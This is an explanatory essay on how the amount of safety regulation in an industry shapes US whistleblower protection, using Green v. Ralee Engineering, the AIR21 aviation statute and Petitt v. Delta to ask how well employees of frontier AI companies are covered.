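# How the density of safety regulation determines whistleblower coverage

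## What do whistleblower laws protect, and why does the amount of safety regulation matter?

A whistleblower is an employee who reports misconduct or illegal activity by an employer, and whistleblower laws forbid the employer from punishing the employee for doing so. In the United States, many of these laws protect a report only if it concerns a breach of law. This condition excludes more safety concerns in industries where the law covers fewer of the dangers. Detailed federal rules govern aircraft and nuclear reactors, so a mechanic or plant inspector with a serious worry can often point to a rule that someone has broken. Few safety rules bind the companies that build the most capable AI models, so an engineer there could have an equally serious worry but no rule to point to.

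In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They wrote that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not ..." (quoted in Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025).

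### Dismissal, retaliation and the protected report

Every US state except Montana presumes that employment is "at will", according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL). An at-will employer can dismiss someone at any time, for no reason or for any reason that is not illegal, while most other countries allow dismissal only for cause. A worker fired for raising a safety concern is therefore protected only if a law makes that reason illegal.

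Some of that law comes from judges. In *Stevenson v. Superior Court*, the California Supreme Court traced it to employers who had abused the at-will rule by firing people for reasons contrary to public policy. The result is the public-policy claim, a lawsuit for a dismissal that violates a fundamental policy found in law (Californian lawyers call it a Tameny claim, after an earlier case). According to NCSL, most states accept only constitutions and statutes as sources of such a policy, while a minority also accept regulations, professional codes of ethics or broader ideas of the public good. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that even with a lawyer's help, an employee often cannot predict whether a court will accept the claim.

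The rest comes from statutes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), an agency of the US Labor Department, investigates complaints under 25 of them. OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists four elements that all 25 share: (1) the employee did something the statute protects, such as reporting a hazard or a violation; (2) the employer knew or suspected it; (3) the employer then took an "adverse action", meaning one that would discourage a reasonable employee from speaking up; and (4) the adverse action was connected to what the employee did. This sequence is called retaliation. Retaliation can take the form of firing, demotion or blacklisting, but also quieter measures, such as leaving someone out of important meetings (OSHA, *Know Your Rights*).

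A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate. According to OSHA, an employee who mistakenly believes that the employer broke the law is generally still protected if the belief was reasonable and in good faith, a test lawyers call reasonable belief. The statute for federal civil servants, published on govinfo, defines this test unusually precisely. A belief qualifies if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out could reasonably reach the same conclusion. Under such a test, an inspector fired for reporting a test record as forged can win a retaliation case without proving the forgery.

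### Breach of law or danger

What the belief has to be about divides whistleblower laws into two families.

Legality-based protection depends on an actual or reasonably suspected breach of law. One model is section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which covers public and private employers in the state where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters. An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a "violation of state or federal statute" (as reproduced by FindLaw) or a breach of a local, state or federal rule. The protection is broad in that the law can be on any subject, but there must be a law that applies to the conduct.

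Danger-based protection depends on how serious the danger is, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The federal civil-service statute, for example, protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It also protects reports of violations separately, so a federal employee can rely on either ground.

The Institute for Law & AI illustrates the difference with a hypothetical case. Safety tests show that a model, after a little manipulation by the user, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests tells the government. Section 1102.5 protects the employee only if the release violated a law or regulation. If the employee worked for a federal agency that had built the model, the danger alone could be enough for protection, leaving aside secrecy rules.

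### From a hazard to a protected report

Under a legality-based law, a worried employee must pass through several stages before the protection applies, and the amount of regulation matters only at some of them.

The employee first has to notice a hazard, and regulation helps modestly with this. Rules that require inspections and written records probably reveal some hazards that nobody would otherwise notice, but people also notice dangers without such rules.

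The hazard must then involve a violation of a rule, and the amount of regulation matters most at this step. If a regulation specifies how thick a part must be, an employee who reports a dangerously thin part is also reporting a violation. In the bioweapons example, the employee may have excellent evidence of danger and still fail at this step, because the evidence does not show that any rule was broken.

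The rule must also bind the employer, or at least express a public policy that reaches the employer. In the California Supreme Court's *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), a parts inspector could rely on federal airline-safety regulations because the court found them "tethered to" statutes. More regulation helps at this stage only if it applies to the right people. A law against making biological weapons clearly binds the person who makes one, but it is much less clear whether it binds a company whose model gave the instructions. Bullock and Arnold make a similar point about a model that can plan devastating cyberattacks. After a disaster, an enterprising prosecutor might fit some broad criminal law to the developer's conduct, but an employee deciding beforehand whether to report that conduct can hardly count on this.

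The belief in a violation must also be reasonable. Regulation affects this indirectly, through its clarity more than its quantity. A whistleblower can more easily show a reasonable belief when a measurement falls outside a numerical limit than when the breach depends on what counts as due care. New technologies tend to make this harder. Bullock and Arnold recall that no one was sure whether Napster, the music-sharing service, was legal when it started in 1999, and that US courts were still settling the law for its successors in 2005.

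Finally, the law has to cover both the person who reports and the person who receives the report. The amount of safety regulation does not affect this. Section 1102.5 protects reports to a government agency, to a superior or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not to a journalist. It covers employees but not contractors, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes as a significant gap, since AI companies often use contractors to test their models for dangerous behaviour. Drafters set these limits separately for each law. In the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes*, the antitrust statute covers contractors, subcontractors and agents, but only if they report to the federal government or inside the company. A 1980 law on asbestos in schools covers only employees of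 education agencies, but it protects them when they take the problem to the public.

A whistleblower who passes every stage has made a protected disclosure, but to win the case they must still prove that the employer knew about the report, that it took adverse action against them, and that the two were connected. Having more safety rules does not prove any of these.

### What "density" means

Regulatory density is the share of an industry's serious hazards that fall under some binding rule, not the number of rules. An industry could have thousands of regulations on labelling, invoices and licence fees and still have a low density, because none of them covers the things that could kill people. A few rules can also produce a high density. Federal quality rules for nuclear plants require operators to write and follow procedures for safety-related work, so a short text covers a very large number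 of tasks.

Density can usually only be estimated roughly, because nobody has a complete list of an industry's serious hazards, least of all for a technology whose failures are still unfamiliar. It also depends on which whistleblower law the employee invokes. Under section 1102.5, every local, state and federal rule counts, but many federal whistleblower statutes count only violations in their own field, so the same industry can have a high density under one law and a low density under another.

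### An invented example

The invented figures below show how a legality-based law would apply to 100 serious safety concerns in each of two hypothetical industries. The industries differ only in regulatory density, with rules covering 80 percent of serious hazards in one and 20 percent in the other.

| Stage | Share that passes | Dense industry | Thin industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees notice a serious hazard | – | 100 | 100 |
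| A rule covers the hazard | 80% or 20% | 80 | 20 |
| The rule reaches the employer | 75% | 60 | 15 |
| The belief in a violation is reasonable | 80% | 48 | 12 |
| The law covers the reporter and the recipient | 75% | 36 | 9 |

The law protects 36 reports in the dense industry and 9 in the thin one, although all 200 concerns were serious. Because the rates at each stage are multiplied together, the four-to-one ratio in the second row remains in the last. Low density also limits what other reforms can do. Extending the law to every reporter and every recipient would raise the thin industry's protected reports from 9 to 12, while doubling its density to 40 percent would raise them to 18.

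A danger-based law removes the two rows about rules. If 80 percent of reporters can show a reasonable belief in a sufficiently serious danger, and the law covers three quarters of those, 60 reports qualify in each industry. The dense industry also gains, because its rules had missed some hazards. The total depends heavily on how serious the danger must be. If only 20 of the 100 concerns could meet the threshold, 12 reports would qualify, only slightly more than the 9 that originally qualified in the thin industry. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses both methods. It creates new duties whose breach any employee can report, and it protects a narrower group of employees who report catastrophic dangers that involve no breach.

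Using equal percentages for both industries is a simplification that could understate or overstate the gap. Clear rules should make reasonable belief easier to show in the dense industry, which would widen the gap. The gap could also narrow if reasonable belief extends to employees who are wrong about there being a rule at all. Suppose that employees in the thin industry reasonably but mistakenly believe a rule covers 8 of the 80 concerns that no rule covers. If three quarters of those reporters are people the law covers and go to the right recipient, another 6 reports qualify, and the total rises from 9 to 15.

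### A rival explanation

Workers in aviation and nuclear power may be better protected because their industries have their own whistleblower statutes and specialised regulators. Their long rulebooks may just be something else that dangerous industries acquire over time, not the source of the protection. OSHA lists airlines, nuclear power, pipelines and railroads among the fields in which it enforces whistleblower laws, but not AI. According to OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2019), the nuclear statute extends to employees of contractors and subcontractors. A specialised regulator also gives workers an obvious place to take a technical complaint, with staff who can understand it.

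The two explanations can be hard to tell apart because they can produce nearly the same result. If both industries in the invented example had the dense rulebook, 48 concerns in each would reach the last row. If the law then covered the reporter and the recipient three quarters of the time in one industry and a fifth of the time in the other, it would protect 36 reports in the first and about 10 in the second, which is nearly the same as before.

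In real industries, it is even harder to tell whether dense regulation or a special whistleblower statute explains a worker's protection. Bullock and Arnold point out that the railroad statute protects workers who report "hazardous safety or security conditions", so a railroad worker may not need to report a violation even though plenty of rules exist. The useful evidence comes from cases where only one explanation applies: employees in a densely regulated industry who sue without a special whistleblower statute, as Green did with his public-policy claim, and employees who have such a statute but whose complaint fits no rule.

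If whistleblower coverage depends mainly on special statutes and regulators, Congress could largely close the gap for AI employees by giving them a whistleblower law and an agency to report to. But if coverage depends mainly on the density of safety regulation, such a law would help little as long as it protected only reports of violations.

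## How did federal aviation rules protect a parts inspector in Green v. Ralee Engineering?

Richard Green worked in one of the most heavily regulated industries in the United States, but he had no whistleblower statute to rely on. His case therefore gives some idea of how much safety rules alone can protect a worker. In 1998 the California Supreme Court relied on a federal aviation regulation to let him sue over his dismissal, even though that regulation bound aircraft makers such as Boeing and did not clearly bind his employer.

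### The failed parts

Ralee Engineering made fuselage and wing components for companies such as Boeing and Northrop. It hired Green as a quality control inspector in 1968. By the early 1990s he was in his fifties and worked the night shift in a team of four that checked parts before Ralee shipped them.

Green alleged, according to the California Supreme Court, that in 1990 he noticed Ralee was shipping parts that had failed his team's inspections. He objected several times to supervisors, managers and the company's president. Ralee changed its practice for Northrop, whose contract required it, but kept sending failed parts to Boeing. Green began photocopying inspection reports as proof.

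In March 1991 Ralee closed the night shift, citing a fall in orders, and dismissed Green and others on that shift. It kept several other night-shift inspectors, some less experienced than he was. Green sued, claiming that Ralee had really fired him for complaining.

Ralee replied that this would make no difference because it could fire an at-will employee like Green for objecting to its inspection and shipping practices, which no statute or constitutional provision specifically prohibited. The trial court granted summary judgment, deciding the case for Ralee without a trial.

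### Why Green needed a public-policy claim

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, already covered violations of federal regulations. But the version then in force protected only employees who reported to a government or law enforcement agency, and Green had complained only inside the company before Ralee fired him. He told Boeing about the parts afterward. Congress did not pass AIR21, the federal whistleblower statute for aviation workers, until 2000.

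That left the public-policy claim, which the court had recognised in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980). Tameny said his employer had fired him for refusing to take part in antitrust violations, and the court held that an employer who does this can owe damages. Its later decisions narrowed the claim, and each made Green's position harder.

In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), an employee had told management about his supervisor's history of embezzlement. The court rejected his claim because the information mattered only to the employer. It separated public from private matters by asking whether the employer and employee could lawfully have agreed that the employee would keep quiet. They could have agreed that he would not report a colleague's past, but a contract to help break antitrust law would be void.

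*Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992) was brought by a man who lost his job after supporting a colleague's sexual harassment complaint. He won, but the court ruled that the public policy behind such a claim must be "tethered to" a specific constitutional or statutory provision. The court feared that judges would otherwise mistake their own preferences for public policy. It later added that the requirement helps employers know which dismissals could make them liable.

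In *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994), an employee complained that his company was breaking its own operating practices and union agreements. He also referred vaguely to federal alcohol, tobacco and firearms laws. The court held that an employee cannot use a public-policy claim to enforce an employer's internal policies.

Green's complaint was much like Turner's, since it concerned a company ignoring its own inspection results. The best legal source for it was a regulation, but *Gantt* had mentioned only constitutions and statutes.

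### From the Federal Aviation Act to the inspection bench

Green's lawyers did not find that regulation at first. They cited the entire Federal Aviation Act of 1958. The Court of Appeal did its own research, identified several airline-safety regulations, asked both sides to write about them and then revived the case. The California Supreme Court agreed with the result and connected the statute to Green's work in four steps:

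1. Congress told the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote safe flight by setting minimum standards for the design, materials, construction and quality of work of aircraft.
2. The FAA used this power to write a regulation, 14 C.F.R. § 21.143. In its 1998 wording, it required each "prime manufacturer", meaning a company such as Boeing that assembles the aircraft, to submit its inspection and test procedures for approval. The procedures had to ensure that every article matched the approved design and was safe to operate.
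3. The procedures also had to cover parts made by suppliers, and the manufacturer had to tell the FAA if it left major inspections to a supplier.
4. Green inspected parts that a supplier was sending to Boeing, so his work served the purpose of the regulation.

The court therefore concluded that a regulation can express fundamental public policy if a statute with a public purpose authorizes an agency to make regulations, the agency stays within that authority, and the regulation carries out the statute's purpose. The court overruled *Gantt* to the extent that it had excluded such regulations. It also pointed out that the state legislature had included regulations in the list in section 1102.5, which suggested that legislators thought them important enough to protect people who report violations.

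The court stressed that many regulations would not qualify. An employee must show that the regulation protects the public or advances some other substantial public goal, as *Foley* had required for statutes.

Section 21.143 required manufacturers to have an inspection system but did not specify how thick a wing component had to be or how many cracks it could have, which makes it close to a management-based rule. The court relied on the inspection requirement to distinguish *Turner*. Ralee's quality procedures were internal, but they were also part of a scheme that Congress and the FAA had set up to make aircraft safe. If manufacturers had inspected parts purely by choice, Green's complaint would have looked much more like an objection to a breach of company policy.

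Ralee also argued that Green had never told it that it was breaking federal law. The court answered that he had given enough notice by telling an aircraft supplier that it was shipping defective parts for passenger planes. An inspector can therefore describe the danger in ordinary words, and lawyers or, as in this case, judges can identify the rule later, provided that one exists.

### A rule that bound Boeing

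Ralee's best argument was that section 21.143 did not apply to it. The regulation placed duties on prime manufacturers, and Ralee had apparently never sought FAA certification itself. The court accepted that it "may be unclear" whether Ralee had legally violated the regulations but let the claim continue.

The court reasoned that Boeing would rely on what Ralee said about its parts. If Ralee passed off failed parts as good ones, Boeing could give the FAA false information about the safety of an aircraft. The court compared this with a 1956 federal case in which a subcontractor violated the fraud statute by delivering cockpits with false approval certificates, even though nobody had proved that the cockpits were defective. In the court's view, a supplier may not undermine a safety system just because its customer has the formal duty to run it.

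The court added that an employee need not prove an actual violation. "Reasonably based suspicions" of illegal activity are enough, and the aviation rules made Green's suspicion reasonable whether or not Ralee had broken one.

*Green* protects some whistleblowers even when the relevant rule binds someone other than their employer, but only if it binds another company whose safety the employer's conduct affects. Such a company is more likely to exist when the rules cover more of an industry's hazards. A supplier to an unregulated manufacturer, for example, has no customer whose legal duties it could undermine.

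The regulation probably made the difference, although the court never had to decide the case without it. The trial court had the whole Act in front of it and still ruled for Ralee, and the Court of Appeal thought it necessary to look for specific regulations. Justice Marvin Baxter, who dissented, read the majority as implicitly accepting that a general policy of promoting air safety was too vague to support a claim. But the majority opinion offers some support for the view that the regulation was a formality, and that judges would have protected almost anyone who reported dangerous aeroplane parts. The majority said that Green had based his case on the policy Congress declared in the Act, and it never said that the Act alone would have been too little.

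### The dissents

Four justices joined the majority opinion. A fifth, Joyce Kennard, agreed with the result but would have accepted fundamental policies from any existing law, including judicial decisions. Baxter and Janice Rogers Brown dissented, and each joined the other's opinion.

Baxter objected mainly that the ruling gave employers no fair warning. Companies already struggled to keep up with their own regulations, he wrote, and would now have to learn those governing everyone they did business with. Four years earlier, in *Jennings v. Marralle*, the court had refused to let an employee sue a small business over age discrimination because the legislature had exempted small businesses from the relevant law. Baxter thought it even less reasonable to hold Ralee to a rule that did not apply to it.

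The majority answered that "no reasonable parts manufacturer" could read the regulations and feel free to supply defective parts. This is hard to dispute on the facts Green alleged. It works less well as a general answer to Baxter, because even a supplier that had read no regulations would know not to ship failed aircraft parts, so the warning seems to have come at least partly from the obvious danger. With a more technical rule and a less obvious hazard, a supplier could more plausibly claim it had no warning.

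Baxter also argued that the FAA had chosen to control quality by supervising prime manufacturers, and that judges should not extend its policy to companies it did not regulate. Ralee had submitted evidence that no statute or regulator governed its inspections, and Green had submitted none in reply. The majority had cited air-safety cases from other states, including one in Oregon about a maintenance worker who refused to install a defective part. Baxter pointed out that nobody in those cases disputed that FAA rules applied to the employer or the employee. He knew of no other court that had gone as far as California's.

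His remaining complaint was that the majority gave no test for deciding which of "thousands and thousands" of regulations count. The majority replied that courts already had to distinguish statutes that protect the public from those that do not, and it was confident they could do the same with regulations. Brown called this standard tautological. Under it, an important regulation is one that serves an important public goal, and judges decide which goals are important.

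Brown traced the problem to *Tameny*, in which she thought the court had never explained what makes a policy fundamental. She cited a recent case in which a moving company deducted $35 from a worker's pay for damage he had caused and gave him no more work. A lower court let him sue on the ground that prompt payment of wages is a fundamental public policy. Brown wanted courts to allow such claims only where the legislature had meant to protect employees but had provided no remedy. Regulations might qualify under her approach, but Green would still have lost because the aviation regulations did not apply to Ralee and the legislature had decided to protect only people who reported to an agency.

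Some commentators shared the dissenters' doubts. In the law review note *California Wrongful Discharge Law Turns Toward The Plaintiff*, Vanse found inconsistencies in the majority opinion and asked what was left of the limits in section 1102.5.

### What Green still had to prove

The ruling only sent the case back to the lower courts. The California Supreme Court did not find that the parts were defective, that Ralee had broken a rule, or that it had retaliated against anyone. Green still had to show that he lost his job because of his complaints, and Ralee could point out that it had closed the whole shift. Ralee had also argued that it could have fired him for photocopying its reports without permission, and the trial court had not ruled on that argument.

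### Preschools, hospitals and pilots

The Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, described the decision as a major shift in employment law (*Employees Win Greater Right to Pursue Redress*, 1998). Lower courts have since applied it well outside aviation.

In *Scott v. Phoenix Schools, Inc.* (2009), the California Court of Appeal ruled on the case of Jennifer Scott, a preschool director who lost her job after telling a family that the school had no room for their child. State regulations required one teacher for every 12 children, or a fully qualified teacher and an aide for up to 18, and the classroom was short of staff. The school argued that staffing ratios were not a fundamental policy, but the court disagreed because the ratios protected small children, had existed for more than 20 years and were clearly stated. It upheld about $1.1 million in compensation but reversed $750,000 in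 punitive damages.

*Scott* also shows how much a numerical rule can help when the facts are uncertain. Nobody established which mornings the child would have attended, so her enrolment might not have broken the ratio. The jury could still infer that it would have, because the classroom had already been out of compliance at times. The court left open whether an employee who refuses an instruction is protected if she is wrong about the law. Under *Green*, a reasonable suspicion was enough for an employee who reports a violation. An employee who refuses to take part in one may therefore have less protection if she is mistaken.

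The nurse in *Nosal-Tabor v. Sharp Chula Vista Medical Center* (California Court of Appeal, 2015) had refused to run cardiac stress tests without a doctor present. State regulations allow nurses to perform certain medical tasks only if the hospital has written "standardized procedures", and they list 11 things that each procedure must contain. The appeal court disagreed with the trial court and found a public policy in these requirements, because they formed part of a licensing system that protects patients. It then compared the hospital's documents with the list and found three items missing: a way to check that nurses were still competent, a record of who was authorised, and a plan for periodic review.

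The hospital said that the state health department and an accreditation body had both investigated the nurse's complaints and found no violation. The court gave these findings no weight because the record didn't explain how the investigators had reached them. The court had a detailed list to work from, so it could see the gaps itself. It sent the case back for trial, where the nurse still had to persuade a jury.

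In both of these cases, the regulation bound the employer directly. The cases confirm that regulations can support a public-policy claim, but the courts did not have to take the more controversial step in *Green* of reasoning from Boeing's duties to Ralee's conduct. CalChamber, which advises California employers, still describes *Green* as the law on regulations.

Federal aviation regulation can also block state whistleblower claims. In *Ventress v. Japan Airlines* (2014), flight engineer Martin Ventress alleged that the airline had retaliated against him for questioning whether a captain was medically fit to fly. He said it had made him undergo unnecessary psychiatric evaluations and kept him from working. He sued under section 1102.5 and also brought a public-policy claim. The Ninth Circuit rejected both because federal law overrides state law on matters that the FAA regulates pervasively,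 including pilots' medical fitness. A jury would have had to judge the fitness of Ventress and the captain to decide whether the airline had a legitimate reason for its actions.

The Ninth Circuit contrasted this with an earlier case about aircraft stairs, where state claims had survived because no federal regulation set requirements for the stairs. Federal rules can supply the public policy that a whistleblower's state claim needs, but if they are dense enough, they can also preempt the claim. The court said that it was not ruling out every California retaliation claim in aviation, and *Ventress* did not settle whether a case like Green's would survive. It might, because a jury would not have to set an aviation standard to decide whether he reasonably suspected that parts had failed inspection.

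Sources also disagree about how many other states accept a regulation as the basis of a claim. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2001) described accepting regulations as the majority view, whereas the National Conference of State Legislatures says a minority of states accept them. A worker with Green's evidence could therefore win the right to a trial in one state but not in another under the same federal rules.

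### Section 1102.5 catches up

Green had to bring a public-policy claim because section 1102.5 did not then cover internal reports like his. California's legislature made clear in 2003 that public employees who report to their own agencies are protected, and in 2013 it extended the section to internal reports like Green's.

It remained unclear whether an employee can "disclose" something to an employer who already knows it. The California Supreme Court addressed that question in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (2023). A worker had complained to her employer about unpaid wages, and the employer fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The Court of Appeal held that she had disclosed nothing because, in the Supreme Court's summary, the word requires "the revelation of something new". The Supreme Court reversed and held that the statute protected her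 complaint.

Under the current statute, Green's complaints to his managers and Ralee's president would count as reports to the right people, even if the president had ordered the shipments himself. Green would still have to point to a suspected violation, and he would depend on the FAA's rules to do so.

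## What does the federal aviation whistleblower statute cover, and where does it stop?

If Richard Green complained about failed aircraft parts today, he could also rely on AIR21, the federal whistleblower statute for aviation workers. Its main provision, 49 U.S.C. § 42121, now covers suppliers like Ralee, and it protects complaints to the employer as well as to the federal government. But the complaint still has to concern a violation of aviation rules, so AIR21 doesn't protect complaints about hazards those rules don't address.

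### Who can complain, and about what

OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* sets out the current text of the statute, which bans retaliation by companies that hold FAA certificates for making aircraft or operating airlines, and by their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The statute defines a contractor as someone who performs "safety-sensitive functions" but doesn't define a supplier, so there is some doubt about how far down the supply chain the protection goes. The FAA tells people outside these groups to use its hotline instead.

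The report must relate to "any violation or alleged violation of any order, regulation, or standard" of the FAA, or of another federal law on aviation safety. The text does not require that the employer be the one who broke the rule. This would probably help someone in Green's position, since the regulation he relied on clearly bound Boeing but perhaps not Ralee.

An employee needs only a reasonable belief in a violation to be protected, according to the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in these cases. The statute also protects employees who are "about to" provide information, if the employer knows this. It does not protect employees who deliberately cause a violation on their own initiative.

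Congress originally wrote AIR21 for airline workers. As late as 2015, the U.S. Code's *Protection of employees providing air safety information* (2015) had the heading "Discrimination against airline employees" and named air carriers and their contractors. Some manufacturing employees still won, though they generally had to show that their company worked for an airline. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Decision and Order Granting Relief* (2020) lists a $5,000 award for emotional distress against Figeac Aero North America, which makes aircraft parts.

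The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which Congress passed after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, removed this obstacle by covering manufacturers directly. It also changed the statute's subject from "air carrier safety" to "aviation safety". These changes gave a Boeing engineer a clearer right to bring a retaliation claim. But the Act kept the need for a violation, so the engineer still had no protection under AIR21 for reporting a dangerous design that complied with every rule.

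### How a claim proceeds

An employee has only 90 days after the retaliation to complain to the Labor Department. OSHA investigates, and the department also tells the FAA about the allegations. If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe the complaint, it can order the employer to reinstate the employee, and the order stays in effect even if the employer objects. Either side can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. Appeals go to the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board and then to a federal appeals court.

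The burden of proof favours employees more than in an ordinary lawsuit. They must show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's decision, which Judge Wynn (2026), in *Exclusive Jets, LLC v. United States Department of Labor*, defined as any factor that tends to affect the outcome in any way, alone or with others. The employer can then escape liability only by showing with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have, not just could have, done the same thing without the report.

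An employee who wins can get their job back, along with lost pay, compensation for other harm, and legal costs. The statute does not provide for punitive damages.

### Finding a rule for the complaint

It is often not very hard to find an aviation rule that fits a complaint. Michael Jones, a pilot for the charter company Exclusive Jets, told its president in 2018 that crews were reluctant to document defects. In February 2019, he found problems that made his assigned plane unfit to fly and that earlier crews had missed or not written down. A maintenance supervisor wrote that he couldn't believe nobody else had caught them. Two days after Jones found the problems, a manager said that Jones would be sent home if he did not make his flights. The company fired him later that month for not being "a good fit".

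Jones's complaint was partly about colleagues who ignored mechanical defects, which in many industries would break no law. But an FAA regulation, 14 C.F.R. § 135.65(b), requires pilots to record mechanical irregularities that come to their attention, so failing to record a defect was a violation separate from the defect itself. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions*, the Board found that Jones had "effectively reported violations" of this regulation by other pilots.

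The Board upheld an award of $196,005 in back pay, plus interest, and $15,000 for emotional distress. In April 2026, the Fourth Circuit agreed that the company had retaliated but sent the case back because the Board had used the wrong test for whether Jones had tried hard enough to keep another job.

*DeBuse v. Corr Flight S.* (2024) involved both a specific rule and a very broad one. The employee was observing a flight when the only pilot qualified to fly the plane left the cockpit in mid-air. The pilot also failed to wear an oxygen mask at an altitude where at least one qualified crew member had to wear one. The employee reported the pilot's absence and later refused to train with him. The judge found that the employee had probably witnessed violations of FAA regulations and reasonably believed that further training would involve more, including a breach of the ban on reckless operation.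 The Board agreed that AIR21 protected the refusal. A ban on recklessness can cover many dangers that no specific rule lists, although the oxygen rule presumably made it easier to show that the employee's fears were reasonable.

The Board also rejected a narrow reading of the statute in *Bondurant v. Southwest Airlines*. The National Law Review reports that an employee said Southwest carried cargo in ways that broke FAA rules, and a judge dismissed his claim after finding that his complaints were not protected. The Board vacated that decision and sent the case back.

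### Petitt v. Delta Air Lines

Karlene Petitt's complaint was harder to match to a technical rule, because much of it concerned Delta's culture. In November 2015, Petitt, a first officer at the airline, told a regional manager by email that the company used "fear based tactics" instead of the open-door policy in its safety programme. She asked to meet two senior executives, Captains Steve Dickson and Jim Graham.

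Six days later, Graham suggested that Delta consider a "Section 15", a procedure in the pilots' union contract for testing whether a pilot is medically fit to fly. He had no earlier indication that Petitt was mentally ill. He reasoned that if she could not accept the company's explanations, she might also make poor decisions in the cockpit.

Petitt met both men in January 2016 and gave them a 43-page report. She wrote that Delta had pressured pilots to fly while fatigued, that some pilots were poorly trained, and that managers suppressed safety reports. Delta sent Kelley Nabors, a human resources manager, to interview her. A company lawyer had supplied topics for the interview, including falsified training records and tired pilots. Nabors left the interview concerned about Petitt herself, and nine days later Graham decided to refer Petitt for a mental health evaluation.

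Delta removed her from flying. A psychiatrist working for the airline diagnosed her with bipolar disorder, which disqualified her as a pilot, and she received the result on Christmas Eve. AVweb's *Delta Abandons Appeal Of Pilot Suspension Award* reports that the psychiatrist's fee was $76,000. Doctors at the Mayo Clinic and a neutral examiner found her fit to fly, and in August 2017 the FAA confirmed that she could keep her medical certificate.

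OSHA took more than two years to investigate, although the statute allows 60 days, and then dismissed her complaint. She asked for a hearing, and Judge Scott Morris ruled for her in December 2020.

Delta had conceded that the January report was protected, but Morris still checked whether it was. He connected the fatigue complaints to the FAA's limits on flight and duty time, and the training complaints to its training regulations. The complaints about suppressed reports fell under 14 C.F.R. Part 5, which requires airlines to have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards.

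Graham first raised the possibility of an evaluation just after the November email, which weakened Delta's argument that it had referred Petitt because of what she said to Nabors in the March interview. Morris found that the email was protected because it raised concerns about compliance with Part 5, even though it did not describe a faulty part or an illegal flight, and the Board agreed. According to the U.S. Department of Labor, the Board also relied on Petitt's request for a meeting, which showed that she was about to provide information about a violation.

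Without Part 5, Delta could have argued much more plausibly that the email was a complaint about management style. The report would probably still have been protected, because separate rules covered fatigue and training.

The Board affirmed in March 2022 that Delta had retaliated, but it reduced what Petitt had won:

| Remedy ordered in 2020 | Result |
|---|---|
| Restore the vacation days she used while grounded, or pay $52,522 | Affirmed |
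| Pay her at least as much as Delta's highest-paid first officer from then on | Vacated as a legal error |
| Pay $500,000 for emotional distress, humiliation and loss of reputation | Vacated for lack of evidence |
| Email the decision to pilots and flight managers, and post it for 60 days | Not challenged before the Board |

The $500,000 was far above earlier AIR21 awards for emotional distress and damaged reputation, which had ranged from $3,000 to $100,000. The Board said the evidence was mostly Petitt's testimony about sleepless nights and speculation about her reputation. It let Morris take more evidence and decide the amount again. It also rejected his view that every referral for a mental health evaluation is an adverse action, since airlines sometimes have good reasons to test pilots, but it accepted his finding that Delta had acted in bad faith in this case.

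Delta resisted even the order to publicise the decision. It petitioned the Eleventh Circuit and asked Morris to suspend publication in the meantime. Morris refused in the *Order Granting Complainant's Motion to Direct Respondent to Publish and Post* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2022). That September, the Board declined to hear an early appeal, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

The parties settled in October 2022, more than six years after Petitt made her report. The terms are not public, but FLYING's *Delta Air Lines Settles With Pilot Who Raised Safety Concerns* reports that the sum was believed to be $500,000. Petitt won on the question of retaliation and returned to flying, but the Board set aside the largest part of her award, so the outcome was not the "complete legal victory" that AVweb called it.

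### A duty to look for hazards

Part 5 is a management-based rule. It requires a company to identify hazards in its own operations, assess how serious and likely they are, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and control it if not. The company must also check that its controls work and give employees a way to report problems. Delta describes much the same sequence for its safety system in IATA's *Safety Leadership in Practice*.

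This kind of rule can help an employee who, like the one in *Turner*, complains that the company ignored its own procedures. When Morris considered whether Petitt believed that Delta had broken the law, he cited her testimony that Delta had violated its own safety culture procedures. Because federal law required Delta to have a safety management system, her complaint about those procedures could also be about compliance with federal law.

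The FAA issued Part 5 for major airlines in 2015. In 2024 it extended the rule to charter and commuter operators, some air-tour companies, and manufacturers that hold both design and production certificates for the same product. An engineer at one of these manufacturers can now point to a possible violation if the company ignores a hazard report or never assesses a known danger, even if no regulation mentions the component involved.

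The duty is mainly about process, though. Suppose the company assesses the danger, follows its procedures and decides that the risk is acceptable. An engineer who thinks this decision is badly wrong may have a strong safety argument but only a weak claim that anyone has violated Part 5. The claim is stronger if the assessment left out important evidence or if managers changed it to save money, because the complaint is then about how the company reached the decision.

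### Where the rules run out

Some limits on AIR21 have little to do with gaps in the rules. An employee who finds a clear violation can still go unprotected by doing no more than the job requires. Under the Board's decisions, a pilot's logbook entry about a defect is not necessarily a protected disclosure, and neither is simply carrying out safety duties competently and aggressively. Jones won because he also emailed executives and raised the broader problem of unrecorded defects.

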